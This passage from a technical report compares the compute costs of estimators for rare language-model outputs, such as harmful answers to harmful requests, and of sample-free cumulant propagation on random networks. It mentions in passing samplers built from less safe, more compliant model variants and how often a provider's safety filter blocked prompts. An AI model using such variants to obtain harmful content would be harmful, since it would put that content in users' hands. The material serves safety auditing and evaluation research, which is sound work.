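Even this large run has a relative error of 4.8% at a probability of 10⁻⁷, about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹. Reducing the error at 10⁻⁹ to 10% would take 10¹¹ samples, 23 times as many (own calculation). Yang and colleagues criticize earlier work for using reference values based on so few hits, and they built their own tests from events with more reliable ones.

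Noise in the reference values is small compared with the errors of current estimators. For the rarest targets, the noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.19 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS vary between targets by 0.6 to 3.1. The noise accounts for at most about 10% of that variance (own calculation). It would be a serious problem for a much more accurate estimator, because a method with a 20% error at 10⁻⁹ would be hard to tell from one with a 40% error.

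Selecting targets by their reference values can also introduce a bias. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is too rare for the benchmark, but it has a 7% chance of appearing at least five times in the reference run. It would then be included with a reference value more than twice its true probability, and an accurate estimator would seem to underestimate it (own calculation). If the vocabulary contains many such tokens, the benchmark slightly favours methods that overestimate.

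Parulekar and Liu checked their results by removing targets with few reference hits. On the two-layer model at the roughly symmetric setting, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 40 over all targets and QLD has 53. With only the targets that had at least 50 hits, the losses are 51 and 31, so the ranking reverses. GA-AMLS stays ahead on the other two models (own calculations). Noise in the references probably doesn't explain the reversal, because removing the rarest targets also gives more weight to the common ones, on which QLD is stronger.

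### Which costs to count for which purpose

An auditor concerned about one particular event should count all computation towards that event, including the activations, any new tuning and any training. Plain sampling then has no other targets to share its inputs with, so the benchmark's premise holds. Under this count, QLD uses 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs on the two-layer model, and ITGIS uses 4.6 × 10¹³ if a suitable temperature is already known.

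Yang and colleagues count both training and sampling. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain Monte Carlo. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 needs only 128 samples.

The same gain would shrink for an auditor checking many events on one prompt. If 100 equally rare events each need their own trained model, but one plain sample of responses can serve all of them, an 800-fold advantage falls to eightfold (own calculation). Screening many events should therefore begin with a shared plain sample, which gives estimates for the common events, reveals some that nobody thought to list, and leaves fewer events that need specialized estimators. For those remaining events, the total should count shared activations once and each new search or training run separately.

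In screening, the definition of an event may also change, for example when an auditor adopts a stricter threshold for toxic text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose samples remain usable after such a change. It generates many responses from the original model in parallel, copies promising partial responses and drops others, and adjusts their weights to compensate. The finished weighted responses give an unbiased estimate for both the old and new definitions. A sampler trained for the old event may rarely produce the new one, which would leave its samples of little use. The weighted estimate can also be very noisy if the new event has little to do with the old one, because the method will have copied the wrong partial responses.

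When an audit is repeated after every model update, stored activations and reference values have to be computed again each time, because both depend on the model. Temperatures and other settings may carry over, although Wu and Hilton tuned them separately for each model. If they carry over, full-length tuning adds 29% to the computation for ITGIS when spread over 12 updates, compared with 350% when counted against one (own calculation). An old importance sampler can still give unbiased estimates for the new model if the weights use the new model's probabilities and the sampler can still produce every relevant output. The variance of these estimates may be much higher than before, so the auditor should check it before deciding not to retrain the sampler.

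### What a paper should disclose

Readers can recalculate a comparison for their own purpose if the paper reports each part of the work separately. The following example describes ITGIS on the two-layer model. Entries marked "assumed" are illustrative, and the others come from Wu and Hilton or Parulekar and Liu.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Targets | 1,951 tokens: 256 for each of seven distributions and 159 for hexadecimal strings |
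| Model | 2 layers, width 512, vocabulary 48,262 |
| Input length | 21 to 34 tokens, depending on the distribution |
| Forward passes per target | 65,536 |
| Backward passes per target | 65,536, for input gradients only (assumed) |
| Use of the output matrix | Last position only (assumed) |
| Batches | 256 successive batches of 256 inputs |
| Discarded samples | None |
| Work shared between targets | None |
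| Tuning | 9 temperatures × 100 tokens for each distribution, with 65,536 samples per run (assumed) |
| Time per target | Median of 72 seconds |
| Changes to estimates before scoring | None in 2026; a curve fitted to known probabilities in 2024 |
| Reference values | 2³² plain samples per distribution |

A complete report would also name the processor and software used for the timed runs, and publish each target's raw estimate and number of reference hits. Readers could then apply a different loss, remove targets with unreliable reference values, or count the estimates that were zero.

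ITGIS takes 131,072 forward and backward passes per target, or about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs for 29-token inputs. Including tuning raises the number of passes per target to about 592,000 for a distribution with 256 targets, and to about 873,000 for the hexadecimal distribution, which has only 159 (own calculations from the table).

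## Estimating rare full responses: what one sample includes

Many failures that matter in practice, such as a harmful answer to a user, take a whole response to produce. Researchers who estimate the probabilities of these failures usually count responses, which they call samples or rollouts, but a method can reduce the number of samples by much more than it reduces compute.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five instruction-tuned models give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. It uses importance sampling, drawing samples from a modified version of the target model that complies more often. With 1,000 importance samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, where the factor of 20 corresponds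 to runs with 500 importance samples per request.

This is a ratio of sample sizes, not of measured variances. The plain estimates are also rough, with a relative error at 10,000 samples of 32% for a probability of 10⁻³ and 100% for 10⁻⁴ (own calculation). The true gain per sample for a particular request could therefore be well above or below the reported range.

### Generating, scoring and judging

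A plain sample takes one generation and one call to a judge, a model that decides whether the response is harmful. An importance sample is generated by a modified model and also takes a scoring pass to compute the response's probability under the target model. The response's probability under the modified model is already available from the generation.

Let one generation cost 1, a scoring pass s and a judge call j. If a method needs S times fewer samples, its saving in compute is

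S × (1 + j)/(1 + s + j).

When the two models are the same size, s is about 1 in FLOPs. The table applies this formula to the reported 10- to 20-fold saving (own calculations).

| What is counted | Plain sample | Importance sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1 | 1 | 10 to 20 |
| FLOPs, free judge | 1 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| FLOPs, judge costs half a generation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 to 12 |
| FLOPs, judge costs one generation | 2 | 3 | 7 to 13 |
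| FLOPs, judge costs two generations | 3 | 4 | 7.5 to 15 |
| Seconds, scoring adds 10%, free judge | 1 | 1.1 | 9 to 18 |

An expensive judge brings the saving in compute closer to the saving in samples, because both methods call it once per sample.

The last row is close to 10 to 20 because scoring a response takes much less time than generating it. The 10% comes from Yang and colleagues, who timed both kinds of sample on an Nvidia A100 GPU. An importance sample took 1.10 times as long as a plain one on GPT-2, and 1.14 times as long on Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). Each importance sample includes two scoring passes, one under each model, so it takes about three times the FLOPs of a plain sample.

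Counting forward passes gives another ratio. Yang and colleagues count one pass for each generated token and one for each scoring, so their importance sample takes 12 passes instead of 10 for a 10-token response, and 52 instead of 50 for a 50-token one. That is 20% or 4% more passes, but the measured extra time was about 10% at both lengths.

A program could avoid much of the scoring by calling the judge first. A harmless response adds zero to the estimate whatever its weight, so only the harmful ones need a score. If 30% of the modified model's responses are harmful and the judge's own FLOPs are ignored, the reduction in FLOPs rises from 5–10 times to about 8–15 times (own calculation). However, the program loses a useful check. The weights of all responses, including harmless ones, should average 1, and an average far from 1 suggests that the sampler is missing something.

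### Running two models at every token

Angell and colleagues also combine the modified model with the target to limit how much the weights vary, and these combinations change the computation needed per sample.

Mixing averages the two models' probabilities for each next token and draws from the average. Both models run at every token, so a sample takes twice the FLOPs of a plain one, as before. No scoring pass is needed afterwards, but the target now has to process the response one token at a time, which is slow. Unless the two models run in parallel, a sample also takes about twice as long as a plain one, and the saving is 5 to 10 times in seconds as well as in FLOPs.

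Switching uses the modified model for the opening of the response and the target for the rest. After the switch point the two probabilities are identical and cancel in the weight, so the rest of the response needs no second pass. The target must process the opening before it can continue, and that pass also gives the opening's probability. If the switch comes after 20 tokens of a 300-token response, the sample takes only about 7% more FLOPs than a plain one, and the saving is 9 to 19 times (own calculation, counting no FLOPs for the judge). Angell and colleagues chose the mixing proportion and the switch point by a search, so one of their samples could take anywhere from the FLOPs of one generation to those of two.

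Mixing also affects a larger reported saving. In May 2026, researchers tested a method that blends a target model with a less safe version of it in several proportions. They measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request, then extrapolated to the target alone. On a model with 4 billion parameters, this matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. Because each rollout runs two models at every token, the method uses up to 15 times fewer model passes. If the judge uses as much compute as one generation, total compute falls by up to 20 times (own calculations). The time saving is also up to about 15 times, unless the models run side by side.

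The 30-fold figure also comes from a test of ranking, not of how accurately each method estimates probabilities. The researchers took requests that the target had not complied with in 100 rollouts, and tested how well each method separated those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts from those that produced none. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would do just as well on this test. The result is good evidence that the method can rank requests by risk with little compute, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate their probabilities with little compute.

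### What a judge costs

Angell and colleagues used two very different judges. For the harmful requests, they used a model fine-tuned from Gemma-2B. It reads the request, the response and about 300 tokens of other text, mostly grading instructions. Judging a 300-token response from an 8-billion-parameter target takes about half the FLOPs of generating it (own calculation). The instructions come after the response in the judge's input, so a program can't process them once and reuse the results for other responses.

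In a separate experiment on flattery and invented facts, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which read each response twice, once to rate the trait and once to rate coherence. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters per token, but two readings of about 500 tokens each still take roughly twice the FLOPs of generating a 300-token response with an 8-billion-parameter model (own calculation). Any reasoning the judge writes before its answer adds to this. The table's rows with a compute-heavy judge are therefore realistic.

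A cheaper judge may make more mistakes, and extra samples don't correct them. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, both sampling methods will estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ for a model that never gives a harmful answer. For events rarer than that, money might be better spent on the judge than on more samples.

### Choosing or training the sampling model

Angell and colleagues chose one set of sampling settings for each target model, using 10% of the requests. They generated responses with randomly chosen settings, then calculated how well each candidate setting would have worked on those responses. Evaluating a candidate takes one forward pass per existing response and no new responses. They report no totals for tokens, FLOPs or GPU-hours, so the compute used by this search has to be estimated.

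Suppose the search used 1,000 responses for each of 31 requests. Generating them adds only about 10% to the 313,000 responses in the main run. But if the program scores every response again under each of 100 candidates, it makes about 3.1 million scoring passes. These take about as many FLOPs as the whole plain-sampling run of 3.13 million responses, so the method would no longer save FLOPs.

The program can avoid this by storing the two models' probabilities, because the mixing proportion and the switch point only affect how it combines them. It can then try every combination of the two settings without running either model again. With five versions of the modified model, the search would take about 217,000 generations' worth of FLOPs, and the total saving at 1,000 samples per request would fall from 5 times to 3.7 times (own calculations, excluding the judge's compute). Scoring only the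 harmful responses would reduce the search's FLOPs further.

Training a new sampling model for each event, as Yang and colleagues do, takes far more compute. Their results for events that require three given words in order show how rare an event has to be before this training saves compute overall. They required estimates within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs, and compared total compute in seconds.

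| Probability | Saving in samples | Saving in seconds, with training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,020 | 7.6 |

When the event's probability p is 10⁻⁴, a method that needs 113 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo takes more than twice as long, because it has to be trained first. The published figures imply that training takes about as long as drawing 68,000 plain Monte Carlo samples. At this accuracy, plain Monte Carlo needs only about 3/p samples, since it mostly has to see the event once, so the two methods take equally long when p is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ (own calculations).

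The event would have to be rarer still if computation is measured in FLOPs instead of seconds. For Yang and colleagues' simplest events, which require a single token to appear somewhere in a 10-token response, training takes 213 seconds and uses 38,400 responses. Each response therefore takes 5.5 milliseconds, only 1.2 times as long as a plain sample, but it needs about four times the FLOPs because it involves a generation, two scoring passes and a backward pass. For such events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of about 1,750 times in seconds. The gain in FLOPs is about 560 times (own calculation). The 1.4-fold gain in the table would probably become a loss if measured in FLOPs.

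### Longer responses

Refusals are often short. In one example from Angell and colleagues, the refusal is two sentences long, while the harmful answer to the same request begins a list of steps. A sampler that makes harmful answers common may therefore generate many more tokens per sample than plain sampling.

Suppose that refusals take 25 tokens and harmful answers 400, and that half of the modified model's responses are harmful. Plain samples of a rare event are nearly all refusals, so they average about 25 tokens, while importance samples average about 213. If importance sampling needs 10 times fewer samples, it therefore generates only about 1.2 times fewer tokens. If every response must also be scored under the target, importance sampling takes about 1.7 times as many FLOPs as plain sampling (own calculations, ignoring the request and the judge). With a limit of 100 tokens per response,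 importance sampling would generate 4 times fewer tokens than plain sampling, but some answers might become harmful only after the cutoff.

These lengths are made up, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) measured an extreme case. It estimated how often random prompts make a model produce at least 20,000 tokens, using subset simulation, which moves towards prompts with ever longer responses, and it counted evaluations of the target model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median response was 329 tokens under plain sampling and 3,240 at the second level. For Nemotron-9B, an Nvidia model, it rose from 386 tokens under plain sampling to 20,003, the maximum allowed, at the third level. The medians for later levels cover only newly accepted prompts, so they overstate the typical length of an evaluation there, but responses still clearly get longer.

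For Nemotron-9B, subset simulation used 2,800 evaluations and gave a probability of 0.0093. Plain sampling with as many evaluations has a relative error of about 20%. Subset simulation would have an error of about 13% if its samples were independent, and more in practice, so it is probably at least as accurate per evaluation. If 30% of the new prompts were accepted at the later levels, the 2,800 evaluations required about 6 million generated tokens, enough for about 10,000 plain responses and an error of about 10% (own calculations). For the same number of tokens, plain sampling would then be the better method for this event, although subset simulation should be better for much rarer ones.

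Eshra and colleagues also tested models through a paid interface, where longer responses cost more. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% at the fourth level, which is another reason late evaluations cost more than early ones.

### Queries and tokens as units

Some work on rare responses counts queries instead of samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a bad response for each query in a small test set, then extrapolate to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests.

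The amount of computation a query needs depends on how its probability is measured. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. They point out that this may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful to an attacker. Repeated sampling is closer to what they want to know, they say, but takes a lot of computation. For a query with a probability of 10⁻⁴, plain sampling needs a million responses for a 10% relative error. A test on 900 such queries could therefore take 900 forward passes with fixed sentences, or 900 million generated responses with plain sampling. With 500 importance samples per query, as in some of Angell and colleagues' runs, it would take 450,000 responses, with less certain accuracy (own calculations).

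Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, count generated tokens. They studied an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and estimated how often its 100-token continuations are unusually hard to read, unusually probable or unusually improbable. Their sampler is a random walk through continuations. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result.

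Each step of the random walk generates only about 50 new tokens on average. Dorman and colleagues therefore compared about 8 million steps, plus 200,000 plain samples, with 4.2 million plain samples, or roughly 4 × 10⁸ tokens for each method. If they had matched the number of samples instead, the random walk would have generated only about half as many tokens as plain sampling. Equal token counts mean roughly equal FLOPs only if the program caches its results for the text before the cut. Otherwise it must process that text again, so each step takes about as many FLOPs as a full plain sample, and the random walk uses about twice as many FLOPs in total as plain sampling (own calculation).

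Token counts also don't measure elapsed time. Each walk ran for 400,000 steps and generated about 20 million tokens one after another, while plain sampling could generate all its continuations in parallel in 100 token steps. At 10 milliseconds per token, a walk would take over two days on any number of processors (own calculations). Dorman and colleagues estimate that the same analysis of Gemini, Google's main model, would need about a second of Google's worldwide processing. That may be right as a measure of total work, but the analysis could not finish in a second because each walk has to generate its tokens in sequence.

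Yang and colleagues compared the compute of this random walk and their own method in seconds, counting each of the walk's 128,000 continuations as half a plain sample. By this count, the random walk used 1.38 times as much compute as their method, including training. It found no hits for three events with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, while their method came within about 40% of the reference value on each. With the same compute as the random walk, plain sampling would have drawn 64,000 samples and had about an 11% chance of at least one hit on the most common of the three events (own calculation). The random walk's schedule was fixed and not tuned for each event, so a better schedule might find more hits.

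## Comparing estimators that draw no samples

All the methods described so far run a model at least once. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights alone. Their method makes no calls, however much computation it uses, so it would rank first in any comparison by call count. FLOPs still measure its computation, and dividing them by the FLOPs of one forward pass gives an equivalent number of passes.

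The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function f to each number:

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ f(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … f(W⁽¹⁾x) …).

The network has L hidden layers of width n, meaning n neurons each. The activation function f is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are untrained, independent normal random numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal. The task is to estimate the average of each of the n outputs over the inputs, for one particular set of weights.

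### Pushing cumulants through a layer

Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders follow from a general rule: the average of a product of variables equals a sum over every way of splitting the variables into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For two variables, this gives

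E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xⱼ) + κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

A normal distribution's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly normal and its first few cumulants describe it well.

Cumulant propagation carries these numbers from layer to layer. With means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, it works as follows:

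1. Start with the input distribution, which has μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each nonlinearity, treat the input to neuron i as a normal variable Y with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. The new mean is E[f(Y)] and the new variance is E[f(Y)²] − E[f(Y)]².
4. Multiply the covariance of neurons i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the average slope of f at neuron i. For ReLU, this is the probability that the neuron's input is positive.
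5. After the last matrix, return μ.

For example, the input to a first-layer neuron has mean 0 and variance of about 2. After ReLU, the mean is 0.56, the variance is 0.68, and the covariances with other neurons shrink to a quarter of their previous values (own calculation). ReLU has exact formulas for all these averages, so the program needs no samples.

More accurate versions track cumulants up to a maximum order K. The cumulants of order k form a table of nᵏ numbers, which the program multiplies by W once along each of its k dimensions. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* groups the algorithm with others that alternate exact steps with steps that simplify the description to keep it from growing exponentially.

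Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ if f is a polynomial, and their experiments with ReLU show the same trend. This rate depends on handling variances separately from covariances, as in steps 3 and 4, and on tracking one extra number when K is odd. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the width increased.

### The cost of each order

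The basic algorithm's FLOPs grow as nᴷ⁺¹L. For K ≥ 3, a factorized version stores the largest table as products of smaller matrices and gets the same estimate with FLOPs that grow as nᴷL². These matrices gain columns at every layer, which is why the FLOPs grow with the square of the depth L.

The figures in the table are this report's own calculations, based on the largest terms of each published formula, for a network with four hidden layers of width 256. They use the factorized version for K = 3 and 4.

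| K | FLOPs | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 2 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 730 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 16,000 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 3.2 million |

The user can't choose a budget between these values, although an "augmented" version that tracks part of the next order fills some of the gaps. The program returns the same number every time it runs on a given network, so the error is all bias, and the user can't estimate its size by repeating the run.

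Sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² with about 1/ε² samples, each taking on the order of n² operations, or order n²/ε² in total. The basic algorithm matches this, and the factorized version takes only order n/ε². The proof assumes fixed depth and averages the error over random weights. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The first limit exists because K = 2 already takes order n³ operations, as many as about n samples.

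The factorized version saves at least a factor of n over sampling. If ε² is exactly 1/nᴷ for some K of at least 3, it takes about 1/ε² operations, n² times fewer than sampling. A slightly stricter tolerance requires the next larger K, which reduces the saving by a factor of n (own calculation).

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and computed reference values from 2³⁴ samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of their method outperformed plain sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases using over 100 times fewer FLOPs for the same error. The advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight, sampling performed better once K reached 4.

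They also compared their method with quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random draws. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so their method keeps most of its advantage at two and four layers against this stronger baseline.

Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. Going from four hidden layers to eight would then multiply the error by 8 at K = 3 and the FLOPs by about 3.5. A forward pass takes only 1.8 times as many FLOPs, so the advantage over sampling would shrink by a factor of about 16, or about 32 at K = 4 (own calculations). This is consistent with the measured results.

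### Estimating a rare event

For the rare-event test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used K = 3 on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and gave plain sampling a similar number of FLOPs, enough for 5,695 samples.

With a budget of 5,695 samples, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than this threshold, and it beat every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. Plain sampling would need about 6.3 million samples, or 1,100 times the budget, for a 30% error at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculation).

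Third cumulants matter a great deal in the tail. Let a be the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold, and s the skewness, which is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Leaving out a fourth-order term that the algorithm also includes, the estimate is

P ≈ 1 − Φ(a) + (s/6)(a² − 1)φ(a),

where φ is the standard normal density. At a = 4.5, a normal distribution gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. A skewness of just 0.1 raises the estimate to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, and a skewness of −0.1 makes it −1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is impossible for a probability (own calculations). Corrections of this size help explain why the method eventually fails too. At sufficiently low probabilities, none of the methods tested was much better than guessing zero.

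Two of the other baselines sampled the inputs to the threshold and extrapolated, one from their mean and variance and the other from their third cumulants as well. Both did worse than cumulant propagation, though the one with third cumulants came closer. But the comparison did not include importance sampling or subset simulation, which people would normally use for a probability of 10⁻⁶.

As a rough guide, based on the 34-storey building, subset simulation would need about 11,400 calls for a 30% error at a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculation). If it did as well on these networks, cumulant propagation would lose most of its 1,100-fold advantage for a single neuron. Cumulant propagation would still be far ahead for estimating all 256 neurons in the last layer, because one run covers them all and subset simulation needs a new run for each.

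The budget of 5,695 samples is also hard to reconcile with the published FLOP formula, which gives the equivalent of 12,000 to 16,000 forward passes for such a network, depending on whether the threshold counts as a full layer. With those figures, the advantage over plain sampling would fall from a factor of 1,100 to between 390 and 510 (own calculations).

### What the FLOP count includes

Wu and colleagues counted FLOPs with PyTorch's counter, which they extended to include elementwise operations, such as multiplying two matrices entry by entry. This makes the comparison stricter on their own method, because sampling uses few of these operations.

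Another adjustment favours their method. A cumulant table contains each value several times, because κ(X₁, X₂) equals κ(X₂, X₁). Their program computes all the copies, but the published FLOPs include only the work that a more efficient program would do, and nobody had written that program. For multiplying a full fourth-order table by the weights, their program does 6.4 times as much arithmetic as they count.

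They also assume ordinary matrix multiplication throughout. Strassen's algorithm multiplies large matrices with fewer operations, but sampling could use it too, because a batch of samples is also a matrix. If both methods used it, the ratio of their operation counts would change little.

The constants can be so large that growth rates alone are a poor guide to the number of FLOPs. For the augmented version without factorization at K = 4, the two largest terms in the formula are 1.25n⁵L and 3,083n⁴L. At width 256, the n⁴ term is almost ten times the n⁵ term, and the n⁵ term becomes larger only above a width of about 2,500. Factorization also stops saving FLOPs in deep networks. At K = 3 and width 256, the factorized version uses more FLOPs than the basic version beyond about 27 hidden layers (own calculations).

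The method generally did worse against sampling when measured in seconds on Nvidia B200 processors than when measured in FLOPs, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a small share of the FLOPs that run inefficiently in Python, and they expect better code to fix it.

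These results don't include memory use. At four bytes per number, a full third-order table takes 67 megabytes at width 256 but 275 gigabytes at width 4,096. With four hidden layers, the factorized version would need about 5 gigabytes at width 4,096 (own calculations).

### A contest with its own cost rules

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a competition on the same problem. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's existing methods break down as depth grows and invites any alternative, including sampling. In all three rounds, the budget is equivalent to about 65,000 forward passes (own calculation), close to that of the language-model benchmark.

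The score multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the FLOP budget used, much like the usual product of variance and work. But shares below 10% count as 10%, which can reverse a ranking. In AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, covariance propagation (K = 2) had an error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ after 404 million FLOPs for eight layers of width 256. Plain sampling would need about 12 times as many FLOPs to match that error. Yet covariance propagation uses under 1% of the budget and scores 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, while sampling with exactly 10% of the budget would get a lower, and so better, score of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculations).

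FLOP counts for the same method vary by source. For K = 2 on a network of that size, the formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 950 million FLOPs, 2.4 times AIcrowd's figure (own calculation). For sampling, AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* uses a rough estimate of one FLOP per weight, half the usual two. Comparing this low estimate with a full count for another method would halve that method's advantage over sampling.

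In the first prize round, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

The organizers also changed how they counted computation. At first, each second of work outside the official FLOP counter counted as 10¹¹ FLOPs, so 2.7 seconds would have used up the whole budget (own calculation). In the second phase, they banned such work and allowed 0.4 seconds for bookkeeping. Contestants could still submit lookup tables and other results computed in advance, so the score doesn't include computation done before submission.

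There is no theoretical guarantee that a sample-free method can always beat sampling. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator working from a computation's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Sampling has an error proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of its errors over all N is infinite. A stronger conjecture was that a structure-based estimator could always do strictly better, which required the sum of its errors to be finite.

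*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that makes the stronger conjecture very likely false. The weaker principle is still open. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues did find estimators with a finite sum for several particular problems, so any advantage has to be shown separately for each problem.

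### Recounting for a language model

None of these ratios carries over to the language-model benchmark, because its networks are trained transformers, its inputs are tokens, and its event is that one logit exceeds 48,261 others rather than that one number exceeds 3. A new comparison would have to count the computation needed to handle attention and to compare the correlated logits. It would also have to deal with negative estimates, for which the benchmark's Itakura–Saito loss is undefined.

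Input length alone makes the calculation much larger. Tracking correlations between 29 token positions of width 512 requires a covariance matrix with 14,848 rows and columns. Propagating it through the weight matrices of the two-layer model would take about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or two-thirds of what the layers use in 65,536 forward passes. This excludes attention's own operations and all higher cumulants (own calculations). But one such run could be used for every target token.

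Training is a harder problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects particular high-order cumulants to become important in trained networks, so the estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists tools for producing this advice as still missing, along with a way to handle real-world inputs known only through examples. The shared cost should include computing the advice. It should also include collecting and processing example inputs if the method needs many of them to describe the input distribution.
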